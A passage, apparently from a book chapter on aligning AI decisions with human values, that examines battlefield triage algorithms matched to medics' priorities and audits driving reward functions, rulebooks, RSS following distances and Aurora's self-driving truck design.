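Two of the three models were steerable, and today's models are far more capable than all three. But the test compared the models' choices with labels rather than with medics' decisions. The researcher who wrote each scenario labelled its choices, at least one other researcher reviewed them, and the team designed the labels to be obvious.

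Six casualties reach a field hospital, where an expert has one inexperienced assistant. The expert can treat three patients alone, giving them a high chance of survival, and leave the other three to the assistant, giving them a low chance. Alternatively, the two can treat all six together, giving each a moderate chance. Hu and colleagues label the first choice as high risk aversion, though this label is less obvious than it looks.

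Suppose the first choice gives three patients a 90% chance of survival and the other three a 30% chance, while the second gives all six a 60% chance. Either way, 3.6 patients survive on average. If the patients' outcomes are independent, the standard deviation is 0.95 survivors for the first choice and 1.2 for the second, so the first is less uncertain. But a cautious medic might well refuse to leave three people with a 30% chance, and the label would classify that medic as risk-seeking. Llama 2 made the "right" choice, but its explanation was that treating all six together would probably save fewer people, which the scenario does not say.

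Later systems score the options first, then choose among them in a separate step. In *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a language model scores every option on every attribute from 0 to 1, using five similar examples. A formula then picks the option whose scores are nearest to the person's profile. Adams and colleagues tested this on moral questions from Reddit and on ratings of chatbot answers. Their employer, Kitware (2025), applied a scoring method of this kind to the programme's battlefield scenarios.

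Another of Hu and colleagues' scenarios shows how the formula works. The only ambulance in a rural area can carry one patient. The crew have already loaded a wounded man when they learn that he is an armed robber, and that the shop clerk he shot is inside in equally serious condition. Suppose the language model gives these scores:

| Option | Continuing care | Moral desert |
|---|---|---|
| Take the robber | 1.0 | 0.2 |
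| Unload him and take the clerk | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Medic A's profile is 0.9 for continuing care and 0.3 for moral desert. Its distance is √(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14 from the first option and √(0.8² + 0.6²) = 1.0 from the second, so the algorithm chooses the robber. Medic B's profile is 0.3 for continuing care and 0.8 for moral desert. Its distances from the first and second options are 0.92 and 0.22, so the algorithm chooses the clerk.

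Medic C cares strongly about both, with 0.9 for each. The distances are 0.71 and 0.80, so the robber gets the ambulance. If the language model had given the first option 0 for moral desert instead of 0.2, that option's distance would have been 0.91 and the clerk would have got the ambulance. When a medic cares strongly about both, a small error in the model's scoring can determine who is left behind.

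The formula also gives every attribute equal importance. A low number for moral desert could mean either that a medic cares little about it or that the medic wants to avoid rewarding it. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* reports that the company has since added a step that predicts which attributes are relevant to a decision.

### Scoring the match

An alignment score is meant to show how closely the algorithm's decisions follow the person's. Cohn and colleagues base theirs on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. If p and q are the probabilities that the person and the algorithm give to each kind of choice, and m is the average of p and q, then

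JSD = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

This is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Subtracting it from 1 gives a score where 1 is a perfect match. Suppose a medic picks the option that saves the most lives in 80% of probes.

| How often the algorithm picks that option | Score |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.00 |
| 100% | 0.89 |
| 0% | 0.39 |

An algorithm that always makes the medic's usual choice scores lower than one that departs from that choice as often as the medic does. This makes sense if the medic had good reasons for the exceptions, but less sense if the medic was tired. An algorithm can also get a perfect score without agreeing with the medic case by case. If each makes an exception in two of ten probes, with no probe in common, they disagree on four.

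They may also agree for different reasons. *Position* (2026) argues that alignment methods should mirror people's reasoning as well as their decisions.

### Whether people delegate to a match

Writing for DARPA, Turek (2024) says the programme defines trust as a person's willingness to hand a difficult decision to an algorithm. Several experiments have tested whether a better match increases this willingness.

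Smith and colleagues recruited 263 civilians with no medical training. Each made a choice in four scenarios, then saw an artificial decision-maker make the same or the opposite choice in similar ones. When the choices matched, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great. The estimates point in the opposite direction from the paper's claim that explanations helped most when the participant and the algorithm agreed, though the differences are not statistically significant.

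Cohn and colleagues had mixed results with medical professionals. In a study of 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics, the alignment score did not significantly predict trust for either of the two attributes tested. They used only about 12 probes per attribute. For the next study, they cut each scenario to six probes, added estimates of how badly each patient was hurt, and showed participants the options the algorithm had rejected. Alignment then predicted trust and delegation when the attribute was the number of lives saved, but not when it was quality of life.

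They then changed how they measured the attributes, using a larger group's answers as a reference, and reanalyzed the data from the same study. This time alignment predicted trust and delegation for both attributes. The new method may well be better, but they developed it after the old one had produced a disappointing result, so the finding needs to be confirmed in a new study.

The strongest evidence comes from McVay and colleagues, who studied 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. Each saw the decisions of algorithms that were aligned with them, misaligned, or not set to any profile (the baseline). Alignment correlated positively with trust (0.22 when the algorithm matched one attribute and 0.23 when it matched several). When participants had to choose between the aligned algorithm and the baseline, they picked the aligned one 85% of the time.

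A correlation of 0.22 means that alignment accounts for about 5% of the variation in trust. The two results are compatible, because a forced choice can reveal a preference too slight to move a rating much. The 85% is easy to misread, because Kitware describes DARPA's goal in two ways. *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes it as raising the share of human decisions delegated to AI from 60% to 85%. Kitware's other account describes it as a preference for aligned algorithms over baseline ones, which is what McVay and colleagues measured. These are different goals, since someone who prefers one algorithm to another may still not want either to make the decision.

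The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory ran trials with DARPA's methods in October 2025. Participants learned only afterwards that the "medic" they were judging was an AI. The laboratory's announcement, *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, gives no results.

DARPA (2023) originally planned to move from small units in the first phase to mass casualties in the second. Kitware reports that the second phase, which began in April 2025, extends the work to cybersecurity.

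### Objections to copying one expert

An algorithm that matches an expert may copy the expert's mistakes. The programme responds that the algorithm copies only the expert's priorities, while its medical competence comes from elsewhere. However, an expert's response to a probe does not always show whether a choice reflects priorities or medical judgement. A medic who treats the worst casualty first may care little about the total number of survivors, or may overestimate that patient's chances. The injury estimates that Cohn and colleagues added should help, because everyone then works from the same figures.

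Priorities can also override medical need. *ALIGN* (2025) describes a scenario with a wounded thief and a less seriously wounded person who had tried to stop the theft. A language model with no profile treated the thief first because of his injuries. When its profile was set to high moral desert, it treated the other person first. The First Geneva Convention, which protects wounded soldiers, allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment. Designers could make this shared standard a hard rule and use a personal profile only to choose between patients whose medical need is equal. The rule would still leave a real choice in the ambulance scenario.

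Another objection is that a few attributes measured at a desk may not predict what a medic does under fire. McVay and colleagues tested this in virtual reality, where participants could move freely. They report that the desk-based scores predicted the order of treatment, evacuation decisions and responses to a threat. This is encouraging, although participants knew that no lives were at risk.

The patients have no say in the profile. *Who should decide how limited healthcare resources are prioritized?* reports that people mentioned freedom from bias more often when discussing algorithms that ration care than when discussing humans who do. An algorithm set to favour the medic's own unit would be deliberately biased. Patients don't choose their medic today either, and a written profile can at least be inspected. But one medic's preferences now affect only that medic's patients, whereas a single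 profile copied into all of an army's equipment would affect every casualty.

The most serious problem is that willingness to delegate doesn't show that the care is good. Smith and colleagues' participants knew nothing about triage, and they still trusted an algorithm more when it agreed with them. Medics with the same tendency could trust an algorithm that shares their errors. None of these experiments measured whether patients would do better. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that a rational decision to delegate must also weigh how accurate the system's beliefs are and which actions are available to it.

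*Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* proposes instead that the machine identify morally difficult decisions, leave them to people and handle the rest. Smith and colleagues argue that some decisions have to be made within seconds, so waiting for a human would take too long. The proposal could still work for slower choices, such as whom to evacuate first, if the machine can reliably recognise which are morally difficult.

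## Driving objectives written by hand: scores that preferred a crash to staying parked

The triage researchers measured a medic's priorities before giving them to an algorithm, but researchers who trained simulated cars in the late 2010s mostly chose the priorities themselves. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program drives in a simulator, gets a reward at each step and gradually changes its policy to collect more. They had to decide how many points to deduct for a collision, and the car learned from whatever number they chose.

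*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) audited the reward functions in 19 papers on autonomous driving, dating from 2017 to 2020. Knox and colleagues studied ten of the papers in detail. Only one fully described the problem its car was solving, so they had to contact the researchers who wrote the other nine.

### Eight checks

The audit had eight checks. Failing any of the first four shows that a reward function has a fault, while failing any of the last four is only a warning.

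| Check | Sign of trouble | What the audit found |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | The car earns points for a style of driving instead of its results | 13 of 19 papers |
| Preference order | The reward ranks two trips the opposite way from people | 7 of 9 functions |
| Risk tolerance | The reward accepts more crashes than people do | All 9 functions |
| Loopholes | The trained car has a bad habit that the reward encourages | A racing car that always kept to the middle of the track |
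| Missing attributes | A result that people care about has no effect on the score | No count; passenger comfort is an example |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms count the same result | No count; a collision penalty may overlap with a repair bill |
| Trial and error | Designers tuned the reward until the car behaved | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper leaves out part of the problem | 9 of 10 papers |

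Reward shaping helps early in training. A car that hasn't learned to drive may never reach its destination, so it learns nothing from a reward for arriving, but it can learn at once from points for staying in the middle of the lane. Those points usually stay in the reward after the car has learned to drive, however. One reward function penalised every lane change, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. Another took points away for having the turn signal on.

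One safe method of shaping gives points for entering a promising situation and takes the same number away for leaving it, so driving in circles earns nothing and the best policy stays the best. Of the ten reward functions that Knox and colleagues studied in detail, eight used shaping, and none of those eight papers discussed a guarantee that shaping would leave the best policy unchanged.

An objective designed by trial and error may suit only the learning algorithm, training time and roads that the designers used while tuning it. Trial and error does catch gross faults, which may be why the audit found no spectacular loopholes.

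### A crash or a parked car

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared two trips. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it never leaves its parking space. They assumed that anyone with a stake would prefer the parked car. They could apply this check to only nine of the ten functions, because collisions appeared to be impossible in the tenth paper's simulator. Seven of the nine gave the trip with the crash a higher score.

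One of the seven came with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The car earned 1 point for each metre towards its destination and 0.05 points for each km/h of speed it gained. It lost 2 points if it was entirely in the wrong lane, and at most 0.00002 points for damage in a collision, which is as much as it earned for 0.02 millimetres of progress. A car that reaches 60 km/h on a 1 km trip, then swerves out of its lane and crashes halfway, scores 500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002, or about 501, while a parked car scores 0.

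Here are the scores for that function and four others:

| Driving task | Crash halfway | Parked | Successful trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town streets in CARLA | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| A roundabout | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Town streets, with a separate motion planner | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| A junction | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

(For the crash in the last row, the paper prints −516. Its own formula gives −2,342, and its later calculations agree with that figure.)

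All seven functions that failed gave the car points steadily as it drove, so by the halfway mark it had usually gained far more points than it then lost by crashing. The two that passed, in the last two rows, instead subtracted points as time passed. They were also the only two of the nine without shaping.

Where the papers gave no speed or trip length, these scores depend on assumed values. One of the seven functions was for a racing video game. Knox and colleagues left out the discount factor that most of the papers used in training, because they regard it as an aid to learning rather than part of what people want. Including it would generally favour the crash even more, because the car makes progress before it crashes.

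A better objection is that a successful trip scored highest under all nine functions, so a car that could arrive would score worse by crashing. Ranking a crash above staying parked matters when the car can't arrive, or can't arrive soon. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a car blocked by an obstacle. Like the hospital robot in the busy corridor, it may lose fewer points by hitting the obstacle than by waiting.

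### How many crashes a reward accepts

No real car is certain to arrive, so the third check works out how much risk a reward function accepts. Let p be the probability that a trip succeeds, and G the total reward for a trip. The function is indifferent between driving and staying parked when

G(idle) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Solving for p gives

p = (G(idle) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash))

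At this point there are p/(1 − p) successful trips for every crash, and the trip that ends in a crash covers half the distance. So

km per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length

A reward function might give 10 for completing a 10 km trip, 0 for staying parked and −100 for a crash. Driving and staying parked then have the same expected reward when the probability of completing the trip is p = 100/110 ≈ 0.909, or ten successful trips for every crash. If crashes happen halfway through a trip on average, that is one crash per 105 km. A car that crashes every 110 km therefore has a higher expected reward than one that stays parked.

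The two functions that had passed the second check were much more lenient than this. The one for the junction accepted a crash every 0.11 km, and the one for the crowd a crash every 1.02 km. For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how often drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17 crash, by combining crash statistics for that age group with a study that found alcohol multiplies the risk by 37. Their estimate works out to roughly one crash every 2,000 km, and the strictest reward function they examined accepted crashes about 2,000 times as often. The human figures count only crashes that the police recorded, so they make people look somewhat safer than they are, but unreported minor crashes are unlikely to explain a factor of 2,000.

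### Why designers kept the penalty low

Suppose a city wants at most one crash per 500,000 km. That is one crash per 50,000 trips of 10 km, so p/(1 − p) has to be 49,999.5. With a reward of 10 for success and 0 for staying parked, p/(1 − p) equals −G(crash)/10, so a trip that ends in a crash must score −499,995, or about −500,000.

A beginner that crashes on half its trips would then average about −250,000 per trip. Even with only one crash in 1,000 trips, it would average −490. A parked car scores 0, so the system soon learns to stay parked and gets no more practice. With the original crash penalty of −100, driving scores better than parking once the car crashes on fewer than one trip in 11.

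Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but they argue that the reward should reflect what people want, however badly the car currently drives. Designers could start with a policy that already drives fairly well. They could also start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves. This kind of shaping is safe because it is temporary. The audit tested neither remedy.

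A designer who can use any penalty still has to choose one. Knox and colleagues suggest measuring everything in money, since governments already put a price on small risks of death. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. Designers can also learn weights from human driving, as the next chapter describes, but the same checks apply to those weights.

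### Ranking rules instead of adding points

When a driving score is a weighted sum, enough progress can outweigh any crash. A rulebook prevents this by ranking rules in order of priority. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed the method for driverless cars at their employer, nuTonomy, and described it in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019).

Each rule assigns every possible outcome a violation score, with 0 for full compliance. A speeding rule might count the seconds the car spends above the limit. A rule against harming people might measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that braking still lowers the score when the car can't avoid hitting someone. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, x violates some higher-priority rule less than y does.

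In one of their examples, an obstacle partly blocks the car's lane, and the car has four possible paths:

| Path | Blocked | Crosses the lane line | Too close to the obstacle | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: carry straight on | 1 | 0 | 1 | Shortest |
| B: squeeze past within the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | Second shortest |
| C: cross the line to leave more room | 0 | 1 | 0 | Second longest |
| D: cross the line and swing wider | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longest |

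Suppose "don't get blocked" has the highest priority and "keep the path short" the lowest, with the lane and clearance rules unranked between them. Path A is the worst because it breaks the top rule. C beats D because the only difference between them is that C is shorter. But the rulebook doesn't rank B against C, since B breaks the clearance rule and C breaks the lane rule. The car takes C if the developer ranks clearance above lane-keeping, and B if the order is reversed.

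If a rulebook ranks "don't collide" above "make progress", a crash is worse than staying parked, however far the car got first. Rulebooks are easier to extend than a weighted sum. Censi and colleagues prove that a developer can rank two unranked rules, or add a new rule at the bottom, without reversing any choice the rulebook already made. Adding a rule higher up may reverse some of those choices. Censi and colleagues were using about 15 rules for a limited domain, and estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals.

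Somebody still has to decide the order, and the order can determine what a car hits. In a simulation, two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second, one driving the wrong way in the car's lane and the other in the opposite lane. The car could brake at no more than 3.5 metres per second squared, so it needed 9.5² / (2 × 3.5) ≈ 12.9 metres to stop and was bound to hit one of them. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. When avoiding collisions that were the car's fault took priority over avoiding those that were someone else's, which protects the company from blame, the car stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed. Censi and colleagues think that national or global rules, not engineers, should settle such choices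 after public debate.

Rankings also work poorly when outcomes are uncertain, as the F-16's "do no harm" requirement showed. A car that put the smallest reduction in collision risk above all progress would never set off. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a driving system that ranked its goals strictly and needed a hand-tuned threshold for each one, and they recommend rulebooks partly because these need no thresholds. But rulebooks avoid thresholds only when the outcome of each path is known. Otherwise, someone has to decide which risks are small enough to ignore, which again amounts to choosing a number of kilometres per crash.

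### A following distance by formula

Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) makes safe driving a hard rule, separate from any score. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed it at the driver-assistance company Mobileye. Their paper, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, turns five common-sense rules into mathematics: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, take care where you can't see well, and avoid any accident you can avoid without causing another.

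From the first rule they derived a minimum distance to the car in front:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2B

Here v is the speed of the car behind and w the speed of the car in front. The car behind takes a time ρ to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to a, and then it brakes at a rate of at least b. The car in front brakes at no more than B. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is 0.

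Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), the response time is half a second, and a, b and B are 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0 times the acceleration of gravity. The car behind travels 12.9 metres before it brakes and 59.5 metres while braking. The car in front stops in 31.9 metres. The minimum distance is therefore 12.9 + 59.5 − 31.9 = 40.5 metres.

Whenever the gap is shorter than this, the car behind must brake at a rate of at least b after the response time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this will never hit the car in front, as long as the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than B. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives formal proofs for cars travelling in the same direction and approaching each other in one lane.

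The guarantee depends on the value of B. If the car in front might stop instantly, the minimum distance in the example rises to 72.4 metres, and cars that kept such gaps would hold up traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set these values. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) points out that nobody can guarantee future safety without assuming something about how other vehicles behave.

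*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines the RSS formula for minimum following distance. Intel, which was using RSS in a test fleet with Mobileye, funded the work. The paper's main objection is that the correct inputs to the formula are unknown. A car's own braking depends on ice, slopes, tyres and hot brakes, and it can only estimate how hard the car in front can brake. At 25 metres per second, the minimum distance ranged from 1.4 metres, for a car with excellent brakes behind one with poor brakes, to 727 metres, for a car on ice behind one on a good surface. A car that always allowed for the worst case would stay too far back to be useful on a dry summer day. Another vehicle may also cut in and leave too small a gap before the car can respond.

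They also found a gap in the original proof, which assumed that the car behind brakes less sharply than the one in front. If the car behind can instead brake at 1.0 times gravity and the car in front at only 0.5, the formula gives 12.9 + 35.7 − 63.7 = −15.1, so a distance of 0 counts as safe. But the car behind would hit the one in front during the half second before starting to brake. The corrected formula requires 2.6 metres.

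To deal with unknown conditions, Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operational design domain into many smaller ones, such as flat dry motorway or icy hill, and proving a safe distance for each. The car then has to recognise which one it is in. This lets engineers concentrate on a question they can test, though it doesn't remove the uncertainty.

RSS covers only part of what people want. It is meant to guarantee that the car will not cause an accident, but passengers also want to avoid accidents caused by others. A parked car also satisfies the rule, so developers still need a score or a ranking to get it moving. As of 2024, Abouelazm and colleagues knew of no leading reinforcement learning system for driving that used RSS.

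### Driving rewards in 2025 and 2026

In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) attribute some of the bad driving of simulated cars to complicated, shaped rewards. One popular reward gave points for travelling at the right speed, which is zero at a red light, so some cars learned to sit through the green light and wait for the next red.

Jaeger and colleagues use a much simpler reward. The car earns up to 100 points for completing its route, and earns them more slowly while it breaks minor rules such as the speed limit. A collision ends the trip and subtracts 1 point. This reward removes the traffic-light loophole and most of the shaping, but it fails the second check, because a car that crashes halfway scores 49 and a parked car scores 0. They kept the penalty small on purpose, so that a car early in training would not lose points by starting to drive. CARLA's official driving score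 has the same fault, since it multiplies the share of the route completed by a factor for infractions, which gives a parked car 0.

Their car nevertheless had about 85% fewer collisions with other vehicles than one trained on the older reward. It had also trained on 30 times as much data, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the reward, although the older reward had worked badly when they tried to scale up its training. A car that crashes loses the rest of its route, which may be enough to teach a learner to avoid crashes in a simulator, but deciding whether a car that still crashes sometimes should be on the road takes more than that.

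Knox and colleagues had pointed out another weakness of rewarding route completion. A taxi that always drops its passengers halfway scores the same as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, though most passengers would prefer the second.

Other recent rewards do penalize a crash, but only lightly. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) trains cars for simulated traffic, *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) trains one to cross intersections, and *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) trains one for city streets. The table applies the third check to their rewards for arriving and crashing. In it, a parked car scores 0, a crash ends the trip halfway, and smaller rewards along the way are left out.

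| Task | Arriving | Crash | Trip lengths per crash at indifference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated traffic | 1 | −0.75 | 1.25 |
| Intersections | 100 | −50 | 1.0 |
| City streets, hitting a vehicle | 25 | −10 | 0.9 |
| City streets, hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | 25 | −15 | 1.1 |

On a 10 km route, one crash per 500,000 km would be one crash per 50,000 trip lengths. The objective in the first row penalizes crashes even less in practice, because cars in that simulator can continue after a collision. A car that crashes and then reaches its goal earns 0.25, which is still more than it would earn by staying parked.

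Waiting can also incur a large penalty. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) sets a penalty of 3.5 for unnecessary idling and a base penalty of 5 for a collision, with another 5 for ending the trip. If the idling penalty applies at every time step, three steps of waiting add up to 10.5, more than the 10 in base penalties for a crash. Reward shaping also remains common. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists rewards for pointing along the lane and steering smoothly among those in use.

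*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) scores driving in stretches of 3.2 seconds and gives −5 to any stretch with a collision, whatever progress the car made in it. Within a stretch, a crash therefore scores worse than standing still on a clear road. Over a whole trip, though, the points from earlier stretches could outweigh the −5. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask et al., 2026) sets each car's collision penalty at random to fill the simulator with a variety of drivers. Even the most careful driver loses only 2 points for hitting another vehicle at 10 metres per second, which is as much as it earns from eight waypoints along its route.

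These are all research rewards for simulated cars, and some of the cars have safeguards outside the reward. *Beyond Policy Support*, for example, applies further penalties during training. Some newer benchmarks also treat collisions more strictly. The score used with nuPlan, a simulator built from recordings of real traffic, falls to zero after a collision, so a crash can at best tie with staying parked. But Yang and colleagues warn that researchers still set most weights by hand and don't always report such rules, and that a combined score can rise because the car got better at something easy.

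Abouelazm and colleagues call for software to check reward functions automatically, because driving is so complex that looking for every bad habit by hand is impractical. Their argument is fair for loopholes, but the checks on preference order and risk tolerance need only three numbers, which any paper that proposes a driving reward could report.

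## The Aurora Driver: fixed traffic rules and a learned style of driving

Aurora develops self-driving trucks and calls its package of sensors, computers and software the Aurora Driver. Its engineers write fixed rules for things a truck must always or never do, and use a reward learned from expert drivers for the rest, rather than trying to fit everything they want into one hand-written score. Aurora also argues, more directly than most developers, that alignment is manageable for a machine that only has to drive.

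### The argument from narrowness

Aurora says that combining fixed traffic rules with behavior learned from expert drivers "solves the alignment problem". Chris Urmson, who runs the company, made this case in June 2024. Aurora is building an AI that only operates on roads, not a general-purpose one. Parts of the traffic code are perfectly clear, such as the duty to stop at a red light, so engineers can write them into the system instead of hoping that it will learn them. The code doesn't cover how quickly to slow down when another driver cuts in, but expert drivers know, and the system can learn from watching them.

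Urmson thinks that neither written rules nor imitation would work alone. No list of conditions captures when a small gap in traffic is big enough, and a system that only imitates people will copy their bad habits. Human drivers often roll through stop signs, for example, so the system will too until its developers add a patch. They will then need another patch for the next habit, a process Urmson compares to whack-a-mole.

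But Aurora's engineers also write rules by hand. They start from the traffic code instead of waiting for each fault to appear, so their rules should catch the faults that lawmakers foresaw. The learned part of the system has to handle the rest.

The fixed rules and the learned driving style can also conflict. At stop signs, the rule takes priority, and most people would agree that it should. Whether it should is less obvious for speed limits, because where nearly all the traffic is speeding, a truck that never speeds obeys the law but doesn't drive like the people around it.

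In *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, the robotics writer Paxton (2026) notes that driving a truck looks like a well-defined task, since it mostly means following a highway on a known route. Yet self-driving trucks seemed close to success for about ten years without making much progress. Hardware and money may explain part of the delay, but the narrowness of the task clearly didn't make the trucks easy to build.

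### One lane change, step by step

Bagnell describes a cycle that the truck repeats many times per second. The software proposes a broad set of paths, ranks them, and begins to follow the best one. Then it takes in new sensor data and starts again.

Suppose a truck in the middle lane is travelling at 25 metres per second and needs to take the next exit. In the right-hand lane, two cars moving at the same speed are 75 metres apart. The truck is 22 metres long, so if it moved into the middle of the gap, it would have about 26 metres, or one second, in front and behind. If the driver behind prefers a two-second gap, they would have only about half of that.

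| Path | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| Cross into the right-hand lane within one second | The software never proposes it, because the trailer would tip over |
| Cut across the painted triangle beside the exit | A fixed rule excludes it, because it breaks the traffic code |
| Brake hard to drop in behind the second car | A fixed rule excludes it, because a van close behind would hit the truck |
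| A: move into the gap now | The learned reward scores it |
| B: ease off until the gap is bigger, then move | The learned reward scores it |
| C: stay in lane and take the following exit | The learned reward scores it |

The software proposes only paths that the truck can physically drive, which Bagnell compares to considering only grammatical replies to a question. The load affects which paths are drivable, so the system estimates the trailer's weight and configuration itself and compares its estimates with the paperwork (Anderson, 2024, *The Future of AI in Self-Driving*).

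Aurora applies more complex requirements at the ranking stage. For example, the truck may not avoid an expected collision by causing a new one. Bagnell calls such rules invariants, in the computing sense that they hold at the start and every later step preserves them. This works only if at least one permitted path exists at every step. Suppose the truck is travelling at 25 metres per second and a tall vehicle hides a red light until the truck is 60 metres away. If the truck brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it needs 25² / (2 × 4) ≈ 78 metres to stop, so every path breaks the rule against running a red light. To keep the rule, the truck would have had to slow down before it could see the light. Bagnell does not explain how the system chooses when every path is forbidden, whereas a rulebook would at least rank the violations.

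### What a second of someone else's space is worth

To score paths A, B and C, Aurora uses maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The method assumes that expert drivers usually take paths with a high reward, but not always. If r is the reward of a path, the probability that an expert takes it is

P(path) = exp(r) / (sum of exp(r) over all the available paths)

Training adjusts the rewards to make the paths that experts took as probable as possible. When there are only two paths to choose from, the Bradley-Terry formula gives their probabilities.

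The same traffic situation never occurs twice, so the system can't store a separate reward for every path. It has to calculate the reward from features of the scene. Aurora's model takes in a great deal of the scene, but two features are enough to show the method:

r = −a × (seconds of space taken from the driver behind) − b × (minutes lost)

Path A takes one second of space and loses no time. Paths B and C take no space, but B loses half a minute and C loses four and a half minutes. Suppose that in 100 similar situations, expert drivers chose A 20 times, B 75 times and C 5 times. The table compares the best fit to these choices with a first guess in which a and b both equal 1.

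| Path | Experts | Reward, first guess | Probability, first guess | Reward, best fit | Probability, best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: move now | 20% | −1.0 | 37% | −1.66 | 20% |
| B: ease off first | 75% | −0.5 | 62% | −0.34 | 75% |
| C: next exit | 5% | −4.5 | 1% | −3.05 | 5% |

The best fit has a = 1.66 and b = 0.68. The truck chooses B, which has the highest reward. ("Maximum entropy" refers to how little the method assumes. Many sets of probabilities would match the average space taken and the average time lost by the experts, and the formula gives the most evenly spread of them.)

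On the next cycle, the driver behind may have slowed slightly, so that moving over would take only a tenth of a second of their space. The reward for A rises to −0.17, above the −0.34 for B, and the truck moves over. Urmson asks whether a driver who slows down is making room. In this example, the driver's intention doesn't matter as long as the car keeps to the lower speed. If the driver was only glancing at a phone and then speeds up again, both the prediction and the decision based on it were wrong.

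In the best fit, one second of another driver's space is also worth about two and a half minutes of the truck's time (1.66 divided by 0.68). This value judgement came from what experts did, including any who were running late; no engineer chose it and no driver stated it. In the aircraft and triage cases, people at least saw the options and said which they preferred.

Demonstrations also provide little information about how bad the worst outcomes are. If 1,000 experts all avoid a path that ends in a crash, its reward is probably at least ln(1,000) ≈ 7 below that of the usual path, but we can't tell from the data whether the difference is 7 or 700. The researchers who wrote driving rewards by hand set the crash penalty far too low, and a reward learned only from good driving may have the same flaw. This is a strong reason to exclude crashes with a fixed rule, though someone still has to decide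 what risk of a crash is small enough to ignore.

### Events that experts have never met

When Aurora has no useful demonstrations of an event, it simulates the event and asks people to label it. Someone might watch a simulated car come the wrong way up the motorway, compare two responses by the truck and mark the better one. The same model can learn from both demonstrations and comparisons, because a comparison is a choice between two paths. According to Bagnell, researchers first used such comparisons to learn rewards for robots choosing routes over rough ground, and developers of language models later adopted the idea.

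Bagnell (2024), in *AI Transparency*, adds that a version of Aurora's own driving software labels the scenes before human experts check them. The software works on recordings, so it can use what happened later to interpret an earlier moment. Labelling is much faster this way, but some of the software's mistakes may survive, because a person checking a completed label can miss an error they would not have made themselves.

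The labellers may never have met a wrong-way driver either, but they can usually still judge which response was better. Their judgments are only reliable if the simulation is realistic. If the simulated driver never swerves, they may approve a path that would be fatal when a real one does.

### The concepts behind a rule

Fixed rules have to be written in terms of concepts, so Aurora divides the driving task into predictions that engineers can inspect, such as the colour of a traffic light, the positions of other vehicles and what their drivers will probably do next.

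Bagnell's example is a truck that fails to move when the light turns green. The software may have missed the light, misread its colour, or wrongly predicted that an approaching car would run its red light. It may also have made all of these predictions correctly and still made the wrong decision. Engineers can look up each prediction, find the faulty one and test the repair. With a single network that turns camera images directly into steering, they could only add training data without knowing whether it would fix the fault.

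Separate predictions should also need less testing. Suppose a scene has ten aspects, such as the traffic light, the weather and the nearest car, and each can take ten forms. There are 10¹⁰ possible scenes, but if engineers can check each aspect alone, they only have to test 100 forms. Bagnell similarly writes that a test of the traffic-light model need not include every combination of other vehicles. But in real scenes the aspects interact, as when a tall vehicle hides the traffic light or low sun washes out its colour. The truck can also make a bad decision from ten correct predictions, so Aurora still has to test the whole system.

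These predictions also limit what a fixed rule can guarantee. The rule applies to the road as the truck's machine-learned software perceives it, so if the software mistakes a red light for a green one, the truck can drive through it without breaking the rule.

"Roadway" is harder to define than "red light". Someone has to decide whether it includes the shoulder, which a truck may need in an emergency. Roadworks can also move the lanes overnight, so the map no longer matches the road. Anderson writes that the truck then relies on what it observes and reports the change to the rest of the fleet. This is sensible, but it means the truck partly estimates for itself the boundary it must never cross.

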